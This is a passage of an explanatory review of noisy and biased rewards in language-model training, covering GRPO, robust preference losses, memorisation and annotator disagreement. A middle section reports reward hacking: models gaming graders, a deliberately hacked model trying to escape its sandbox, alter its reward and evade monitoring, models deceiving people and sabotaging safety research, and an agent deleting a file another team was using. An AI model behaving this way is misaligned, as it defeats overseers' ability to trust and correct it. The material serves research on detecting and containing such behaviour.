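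False passes also make up a larger share of all passes on harder problems. Suppose a grader passes 2% of wrong attempts and never rejects a correct one. On a problem that the model solves half the time, about 2% of the passes are false. On a problem that it solves 1% of the time, 1% of attempts are correct and another 1.98% pass by mistake, so about two thirds of the passes are false.

### Robust versions of GRPO

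Using the median as the baseline instead of the mean doesn't solve this problem. With one false pass and seven failures, the median reward is 0. The failures then get an advantage of 0 instead of −0.38, but the false pass still gets a positive advantage.

A group with one correct solution has the same eight rewards, so no formula that uses only the rewards can tell the two cases apart. A redescending method might ignore any isolated pass, but it would then discard the rare correct solutions that the model most needs to learn from. A developer needs other evidence, such as more tests or a review of the solution, to tell a false pass from a real one.

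Robust averages can still help with other kinds of noise in GRPO. In small groups, one unusually high reward can raise the mean enough to change the sign of another attempt's advantage. Suppose five attempts have rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 1. The mean is 0.39, so the attempt with 0.35 gets a negative advantage even though it is the second best. The median is 0.3, which makes that advantage positive. *MC-GRPO* (2026) uses a median baseline for this reason. It samples one extra attempt per prompt so that the group has an odd number of attempts, and leaves the attempt at the median out of the update. With this method, training on two attempts per prompt came within about 1% of the accuracy from training on eight.

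*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) deals with outliers among tokens. GRPO often updates the policy on attempts from a slightly older version, and corrects for the difference by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. A few tokens can have very large ratios. If nine tokens have a ratio of 1 and a tenth has a ratio of 10, the arithmetic mean is 1.9 but the geometric mean is 1.26. Replacing GRPO's arithmetic mean with a geometric mean raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by about 4 percentage points. The method makes the updates more stable, but it gives a false pass the same advantage as before.

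### Random errors and repeated errors

Training can tolerate a lot of random grading error. If a grader reverses 40% of its verdicts at random, a correct attempt earns 0.6 on average and a wrong one 0.4. The training signal is weaker but still favours correct attempts. Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tried this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% when the grader made no errors.

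But a real test suite usually makes the same mistake each time it grades the same program. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how much this matters. The example is again the hard problem, where 1% of attempts are correct and the grader passes 2% of wrong ones, with β set to 0.1.

| How the grader makes mistakes | Correct answers before training | Correct answers under the best policy |
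|---|---|---|
| Each check of a wrong answer has a 2% chance of passing it | 1% | 99.5% |
| The same 2% of wrong answers always pass | 1% | 34% |

If the grader's mistakes are random, a wrong answer earns 0.02 on average, so the policy moves to the correct ones. But if the grader repeats the same mistakes, some wrong answers earn as much as correct ones. Training then multiplies the probability of both by the same factor, so two thirds of the passing answers remain wrong. Because 99.9% of the answers would pass, the training curve would look excellent.

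A policy can learn to exploit a grader's repeated mistake only if it first triggers that mistake by chance. If a model would find an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts will include it less than 0.1% of the time. This may be why researchers sometimes struggle to produce reward hacking in small models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained open models with verifiers that had known weaknesses. The models learned to exploit these weaknesses very slowly, if at all, unless told to look for exploits. More capable models may find the same weaknesses much sooner.

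### Why random rewards can raise scores

In 2025, Shao and colleagues showed in *Spurious Rewards* that some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with several kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
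| Answers that match the model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about which attempts are correct, so the improvement must come from the model and the training algorithm. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote its reasoning as computer code in about 65% of answers, although it couldn't run the code. These answers were correct more often than the others. After training, even with random rewards, the share of answers that used code rose to over 90%.

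Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping in GRPO, which limits how much each update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before clipping stops the increase. The limit for a token at 0.9 would be 1.08, above the maximum probability of 1, so clipping never stops its increase. Over many random updates, the policy therefore drifts towards what it already tends to do. Qwen's existing habit happened to be useful, but the same rewards often did nothing for Llama and OLMo models, which lacked it.

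Contamination of the benchmark may explain part of the gain. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions, but for none on a newer benchmark. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that the model couldn't have seen. The model improved steadily on these when trained with accurate rewards, but not with random or incorrect ones.

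These results also make it harder to interpret experiments with noisy graders. Lv and colleagues raised their Qwen model's accuracy above 70% by rewarding phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking any answers. So their result with 40% of verdicts reversed may partly reflect abilities the model had before training. A convincing test of a noisy grader needs models from several families and problems that are new to all of them.

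### A model trained on flawed environments

Anthropic saw reward hacking in a production model in February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Xataka, the model began writing comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. It also exploited a reward for honesty by adding many caveats, which raised its score. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the training environment before continuing.

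To see what greater exposure to bad environments would do, Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which they had found reward hacking or judged it possible. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes the study (Qi and colleagues, August 2026) and uses the researchers' nickname for the model, "Hacker Opus". News reports of a company statement on 31 August describe what appears to be the same model.

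In simulations, the model tried to escape from its sandbox (the isolated system it ran in), attack internal and outside systems, change its own reward function, and get around safety monitoring. ITmedia reports that Anthropic found no comparable behaviour in the same model before this training, or in its released models. The comparison with the earlier version is more informative, because the released models could differ in many other ways.

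The model behaved badly mostly on tasks that looked graded. Astral Codex Ten reports that it did no worse than the ordinary Opus on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, or to escape onto the internet when someone tried to persuade it to. But it would do such things if the researchers said it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

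In earlier work, from November 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and trained it in real programming environments. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model learned to cheat and also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. This resembles the emergent misalignment that follows fine-tuning on bad advice. Training with human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in programming tasks.

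The difference may come from how the model interprets cheating, though nobody has shown this. In the 2025 experiments, misalignment fell sharply when the training prompt said that reward hacking was allowed, and was highest when the prompt strictly warned against reward hacking. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the newer model may have seen hacking a grader as part of passing its training, so it had no reason to treat itself as malicious in general.

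Confinement of the hacks to graded tasks would be reassuring if people could keep graded and ungraded tasks apart. But a coding agent often works on projects that come with tests, and its user may tell it to make them pass, so the job could look much like a training task to the model. There is some evidence that the separation holds in practice. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist says that he uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable every day and hasn't seen them try the elaborate hacks that researchers report from benchmarks. However, this is one person's experience, and rare behaviour would be easy to miss.

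### Reward-seeking

When developers repair a grader, a model that has learned one exploit may stop using it, but a model that has learned to work out what graders reward could move on to the next weakness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second behaviour reward-seeking. The study, by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it by whether a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

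Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model might skip difficult tests out of habit, without representing a grader, and a reward-seeker might behave perfectly because it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. In one example, a late training checkpoint had to produce a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

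To measure reward-seeking, the researchers had to change a model's beliefs without simply giving it instructions, which it might distrust. They wrote imitation articles, textbooks and papers that treated a made-up fact as true, and fine-tuned the model on them. One set of documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing loops in the Python language) while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The measure is

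grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the grader prefers loops)

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that follows OpenAI's leadership has a negative gap. A model that had learned only about the grader might infer that users like comprehensions too and use them for that reason, so the two authorities must conflict.

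Højmark and colleagues applied the test to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of o3 without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed small, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The late checkpoint's beliefs about the grader affected whether it kept its promise much more than the early checkpoint's did. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

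The researchers checked the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards had an average gap of 86 points for comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They also trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

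The main result comes from a single training run without safety training, so we can't infer from it how reward-seeking the released o3 was. Still, it makes good results on alignment tests harder to trust, because a reward-seeker that believes a test rewards honesty will be honest in the test and may behave differently where it thinks nobody is grading.

### Confining detected hacks with GRAFT

Developers often use a monitor to detect hacks during training. They could give the flagged attempts a low reward, but the policy might then learn to hack in ways the monitor misses. They could also drop the flagged attempts, but the policy would still train on the hacks the monitor misses.

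*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) proposes GRAFT, a method that keeps the hacks in training but tries to confine what the model learns from them. It builds on gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced to control which training examples update which parts of a network.

GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two adapters, which are small sets of trainable parameters. The developer will keep one adapter and remove the other. Training then works as follows:

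1. The model attempts tasks with both adapters switched on.
2. A monitor flags attempts that look like reward hacks.
3. Unflagged attempts update the adapter that the developer will keep. Flagged attempts have no effect on it, because the method multiplies their part of the gradient by zero.
4. The model also attempts tasks in a separate "anchor" environment with only the kept adapter switched on. These attempts update that adapter too.
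5. After training, the developer removes the other adapter.

The fourth step is included because people will use the model without the removable adapter, and training only with both adapters would never directly optimise that version. The anchor environment resembles the main one but doesn't allow hacks. In one experiment, it was the same environment with a penalty for attempts that the monitor flagged, so the kept adapter's training still depended on the monitor.

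The removable adapter may also reduce how much the kept adapter learns from some of the hacks that the monitor misses. In a simple policy that chooses between hacking and honest work, the update from a rewarded hack is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of hacking. If the removable adapter has already raised p from 0.1 to 0.95, the kept adapter's update from a missed hack is proportional to 0.05 instead of 0.9. This works only if the missed hacks resemble the detected ones, so the removable adapter offers little protection against a new exploit that the monitor has never flagged.

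Good labels seem to matter a lot. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tried to set up the removable adapter without labelled examples of hacks and suppressed about 63% of the hacking, whereas earlier approaches with labelled examples suppressed nearly all of it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model was very good at detecting clear-cut hacks in programming tasks and that extra hidden tests added little, although ambiguous cases are harder.

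GRPO creates a further difficulty for any method that blocks a hack's gradient. If the hack is the only pass in a group of eight and the developer leaves it in when calculating the mean, the seven honest failures still get an advantage of −0.38 each. If the developer removes it first, the remaining rewards are all zero and the model learns nothing from the group. That is the right outcome for a false pass, but a monitor that wrongly flags a rare correct solution as a hack would discard the only useful attempt.

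### How often current models cheat

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) described models from several developers exploiting bugs in its scoring code. When METR asked the models about cheating, they disavowed it and showed that they knew users didn't want it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

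More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which in December 2026 listed results for 20 models on a reward hacking test. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The rates below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Fakti.bg's report on the tracker, *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

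| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test counts other behavior besides attempts to fool a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The rates also depend on the scenarios, so one can't compare them directly with Thaman's. But every model faced the same scenarios, so the choice of scenarios alone can't explain such large differences between models. These differences suggest that developers can greatly reduce the kinds of cheating in the test, though a model could also have a very low rate because it has learned to tell when someone is checking.

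## When is the unusual data point the one that matters?

Robust methods rely on the bulk of the data. They can therefore discard a correct example of something rare, or the labels from a minority of people whom an answer would seriously harm. They also leave in place any mistake that most annotators share, in which case the few labels that look like outliers may be the accurate ones.

### Types that appear only once

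Large datasets contain many kinds of example that appear only once. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model must memorise the labels of these examples to be as accurate as possible, even though some are useless or wrong.

Vitaly Feldman's definition of memorisation compares models trained with and without a given example. If models trained with it predict its label correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it do so 15% of the time, its memorisation score is 0.8. A high score means that models rarely predict the label correctly from the rest of the data alone.

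Feldman illustrates how not memorising can increase a model's error rate, using a training set of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 types. The frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common type is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the training examples will then be the only one of their type. Each of these types makes up, on average, 0.47/50,000 of new data, so together they account for about 8% of it. A model that did not memorise the single examples and guessed among ten classes would get most of that 8% wrong. Its error rate would be about 22%, compared with a best possible rate of 15%.

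Some single examples help far more than others. In this setting, about 11% of them belong to types with a frequency of at least 1 in 50,000, and these provide 40% of the benefit. Another 37% belong to types rarer than 1 in 250,000 and provide only about 11% of the benefit. But a single example doesn't show how common its type is, so the model has to memorise the nearly useless ones too in order to benefit from the useful ones.

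The same argument applies to an example whose label might be wrong, as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. It doesn't apply to a mislabelled example among a hundred similar ones, because the correct answer is clear from the others. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorising can hurt when a large share of labels is wrong, and that it is unclear how well the theory describes ordinary datasets.

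Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training thousands of image networks, each on a random 70% of the data. They compared the networks that had seen a particular image with those that hadn't. About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6.

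They also looked for pairs in which a training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points, and found 1,015 in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered accuracy on the matching test images from 72% to 45% and overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. The strongest effects came almost entirely from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which are accidents of data collection. But more than 80% of the effects were weaker, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same set of photographs.

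Feldman and Zhang warn that limiting memorisation will harm under-represented groups most. Filtering by memorisation score has the same problem. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, explains that useful rare examples and mislabelled ones both get high scores and differ only in whether they help the model with other examples.

Preference data can contain such cases too. Suppose people usually prefer the answer that recommends ibuprofen for a headache, but one user mentions kidney disease, and the label favours the answer that advises against ibuprofen. A model that has learned the general pattern will assign this label a very low probability, so Hölder-DPO would give it almost no weight.

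### Rare facts in language models

Language models need to memorise many facts, because nobody can work out one person's date of birth from other people's. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites a finding by Lu and colleagues that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared models far smaller than GPT-3, trained with and without particular texts, and found memorised examples in all three text collections it studied.

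Whether memorising helps seems to depend on the task. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that language models can generalise from material learned by rote, but it also lists studies that link memorisation to worse results in logic, mathematics and coding. The worse results make sense if general rules cover the rare cases in those subjects, as they do in arithmetic. Repeating Feldman and Zhang's experiment on a large language model would take thousands of training runs, so it is hard to say how many of the model's memorised examples are useful.

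### Disagreement and carelessness

Many preference datasets publish only one label per pair, which hides any disagreement between annotators. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels in two datasets. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then classified the reasons for disagreement in a sample from each dataset, allowing more than one reason per disagreement.

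| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

More than three quarters of the disagreements involved style, complexity or an unclear request. This figure is rough, since the researchers agreed only moderately about the reasons for the disagreements. Still, much of what a robust loss treats as label noise seems to be a real difference in taste.

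Standard reward models barely reflect this disagreement. On HelpSteer2's five-point scale, a model trained on combined ratings predicted an average gap of 1.57 between two answers when annotators agreed, and 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions.

Measuring how often an annotator agrees with the majority doesn't separate carelessness from dissent. If most people prefer long answers, an annotator who clicks at random will agree with them half the time, and one who consistently prefers short answers will never agree. A rule that removes the annotators with the lowest agreement would remove the consistent one first. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends collecting repeated judgements, which can show whether a person's choices are stable. Even then, there may be no clear line between good and bad annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*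 (2026) measured how inconsistent annotators were with themselves in judging harmful content, and found a continuous range instead of separate groups.

### A mild majority and a badly harmed minority

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to American universities. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on these preferences teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which seriously harms the students who need it.

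Suppose answer A leaves out the grant and is worth 1 to 70% of users and −10 to the other 30%, while answer B includes the grant and is worth 0 to everyone. On average A is worth −2.3, so a designer who cares about average welfare should choose B. The table shows the results of different methods if everyone labels honestly.

| Data | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Bradley-Terry | A ahead by 0.85 |
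| Comparisons | Bradley-Terry, after removing the 10% of labels that fit worst | A ahead by 1.25 |
| Comparisons | rDPO, assuming 25% of labels are flipped | A ahead by 2.2 |
| Comparisons | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | A ahead without limit |
| Ratings | Mean | B ahead by 2.3 |
| Ratings | Trimmed mean, dropping 10% at each end | B ahead by 1.75 |
| Ratings | Trimmed mean, dropping 30% at each end | A ahead by 1 |
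| Ratings | Median | A ahead by 1 |
| Ratings | Huber loss with threshold 1 | A ahead by 0.57 |

With comparisons, every method picks A, and the robust ones give A more support because they treat the minority's labels as mistakes. With ratings, the mean and the lightly trimmed mean pick B. The median has a breakdown point of one half, so it doesn't depend on the size of the harm to the 30%, just as it wouldn't depend on the size of a typing error.

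Using the mean also has dangers. One person in a thousand who enters a rating of −1,000 lowers the mean by 1, whether that person is desperate or dishonest. Bounding the reward prevents this, but if the lowest possible rating were −2, the mean for A would be +0.1 and A would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that following whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

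### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input, such as an annotator's income. They prove that with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers, a Bradley-Terry model ranks the answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another answer from the same pool.

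The ranking can therefore depend on which other answers are in the pool. If the example also includes two poor answers, C and D, the majority might rank the four A, B, C, D while the minority ranks them B, C, D, A. Answer A then beats each of the others 70% of the time. B beats A only 30% of the time but always beats C and D, for an average of 77%, so the reward model scores B higher. If the pool contained only one poor answer, B would average 65% and A would win. A voter can also exploit this rule by ranking a strong rival to their favorite answer last.

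Disagreement does little damage if it varies in the same way for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry ranking then generally matches the ranking by average value. The Bradley-Terry ranking can be wrong when some answers are much more divisive than others, and no other method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone, because different values can produce the same labels. In the example, everyone would give the same labels if A's value to the minority were −0.5 instead of −10, but A would then average +0.55 and be the better choice.

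### Distributional and personalised rewards

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Developers can then judge an answer cautiously, by the low end of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on the HH dataset. In half of its comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one, but the data given to the reward model didn't include which criterion they had used. The table shows how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The cautious versions score an answer by the value it has a 99% chance of exceeding.

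| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Distribution over fixed values | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution over fixed values, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from caution, and predicting a distribution didn't help by itself. In the Pell Grant example, the cautious rule would choose B if the model had learned the true values. But it would also reject an answer worth 10 to 98% of users because the other 2% would lose 1.

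Those values are hard to learn from preferences alone. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that if a model predicts a normal distribution for each answer, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. They solve this by adding two labels for each answer, which record whether it is above a low threshold and a high one. With thresholds of 0 and 1, if 84% of people put an answer above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 2. In their experiments, the extra labels came from other reward models or AI judges, so the learned spread may not reflect real differences between people.

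A normal distribution also can't represent two opposed groups. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance as answer A would imply that 32% of users prefer A to B, when 70% do. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that human disagreement often forms clusters or opposite camps, and proposes a model that can predict distributions with several peaks.

Personalised reward models are meant to give each user the answer that is better for them. In the example, showing A to the majority and B to the minority would be worth 0.7 on average, more than giving everyone the same answer. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies how to infer a new person's reward function from a few of their choices. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) aims to do this without annotators' identities in the training data.

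Mistakes about who the user is can be harmful. If a wrong guess harms a minority user ten times as much as a majority user, the system should show A only if it is at least 91% sure that the user belongs to the majority. Personalisation also doesn't settle questions where one person's answer affects others, such as whether to help with a dangerous request. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and handling each differently. A majority vote might then be suitable for judging whether an answer is factually correct, but not for deciding whether it harms a minority.

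### Biases that most annotators share

If ten thermometers all read 2 degrees too high, their mean, median and trimmed mean will all be 2 degrees too high. The same happens when nearly all annotators overrate long, fluent or agreeable answers. Their labels agree with one another, so a robust method has no basis for treating them as outliers.

Optimisation then makes even a modest bias much worse, because the best policy depends exponentially on the reward.

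*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured such effects in a 435-million-parameter reward model trained on HH and other data. GPT-4 Turbo marked 19 features of each conversation, and the researchers estimated how much each feature added to the reward when the others stayed the same. Harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence added 0.81, nearly 40% as much. Eloquence had added 1.40 before the model trained on HH, so this bias came at least partly from the earlier data. Rewriting answers in a more positive tone often made the model disagree more with the human labels.

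The reward model also ranked 26% of the pairs against their human labels. This is close to the 25% of HH labels that Fujisawa and colleagues estimated to be wrong, but both figures come from disagreements between models and people. GPT-4 Turbo tended to agree with the reward model on these pairs. The human labels may be wrong, or the two models may share a preference that the annotators didn't have.

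Shared biases can also come from the choice of annotators. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites a finding by Santurkar and colleagues that language models' opinions match those of liberal, educated, Western groups more closely than those of other groups. If all the annotators come from similar backgrounds, their shared opinions will look like a consensus.

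### Separating quality from style

Developers can correct for a known bias, for instance by training one part of the reward model to predict length and another to predict quality. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, want to avoid having to list every bias in advance. Their method, CausalRM, divides the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts:

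1. The reward depends only on the first part, which a penalty keeps as small as possible.
2. A second network tries to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training changes the representation to make it fail.
3. A third network reconstructs the original representation from both parts, so that the model can't simply discard information.

Yang and colleagues report better results on mathematics and dialogue, and less sensitivity to length and flattery. However, their method learns from the same preference labels as any other reward model. If annotators choose answers because they are long, length helps to predict the labels, and the second step removes length from the part that the reward ignores. The penalty in the first step may remove weak or redundant clues, but it can't separate biases that annotators share from good reasons for preferring an answer.

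A developer could learn more by changing one feature at a time. If people prefer an answer after someone pads it without adding information, length itself affects their choice. The developer still has to decide whether that preference is a mistake. Some of it may not be a mistake, since length was the most common reason for disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*.

### The wrong model of human choice

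To infer what people want from what they choose, a system needs a model of how wants lead to choices. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people choose the better option more often than not, and that their mistakes are random. In 2017, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned about wrong assumptions like these in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions. If the model of human behaviour is wrong, the system can infer the wrong goals however much behaviour it observes.

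Suppose someone wants to stop smoking but gives in to the craving 80% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model would assign smoking a value to this person 1.39 points above not smoking. A model that allows for cravings could assign it a value 2 points below not smoking, with the craving adding 3.39. Both models predict an 80% chance of smoking, so testing them on more days of the same behaviour can't show which is right.

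As with the fluent but false medical answers, a robust method would discard the 20% of choices that reflect the real goal. The person's choices when the craving is weak, such as whether to pay for a course to help them quit, would be more informative.
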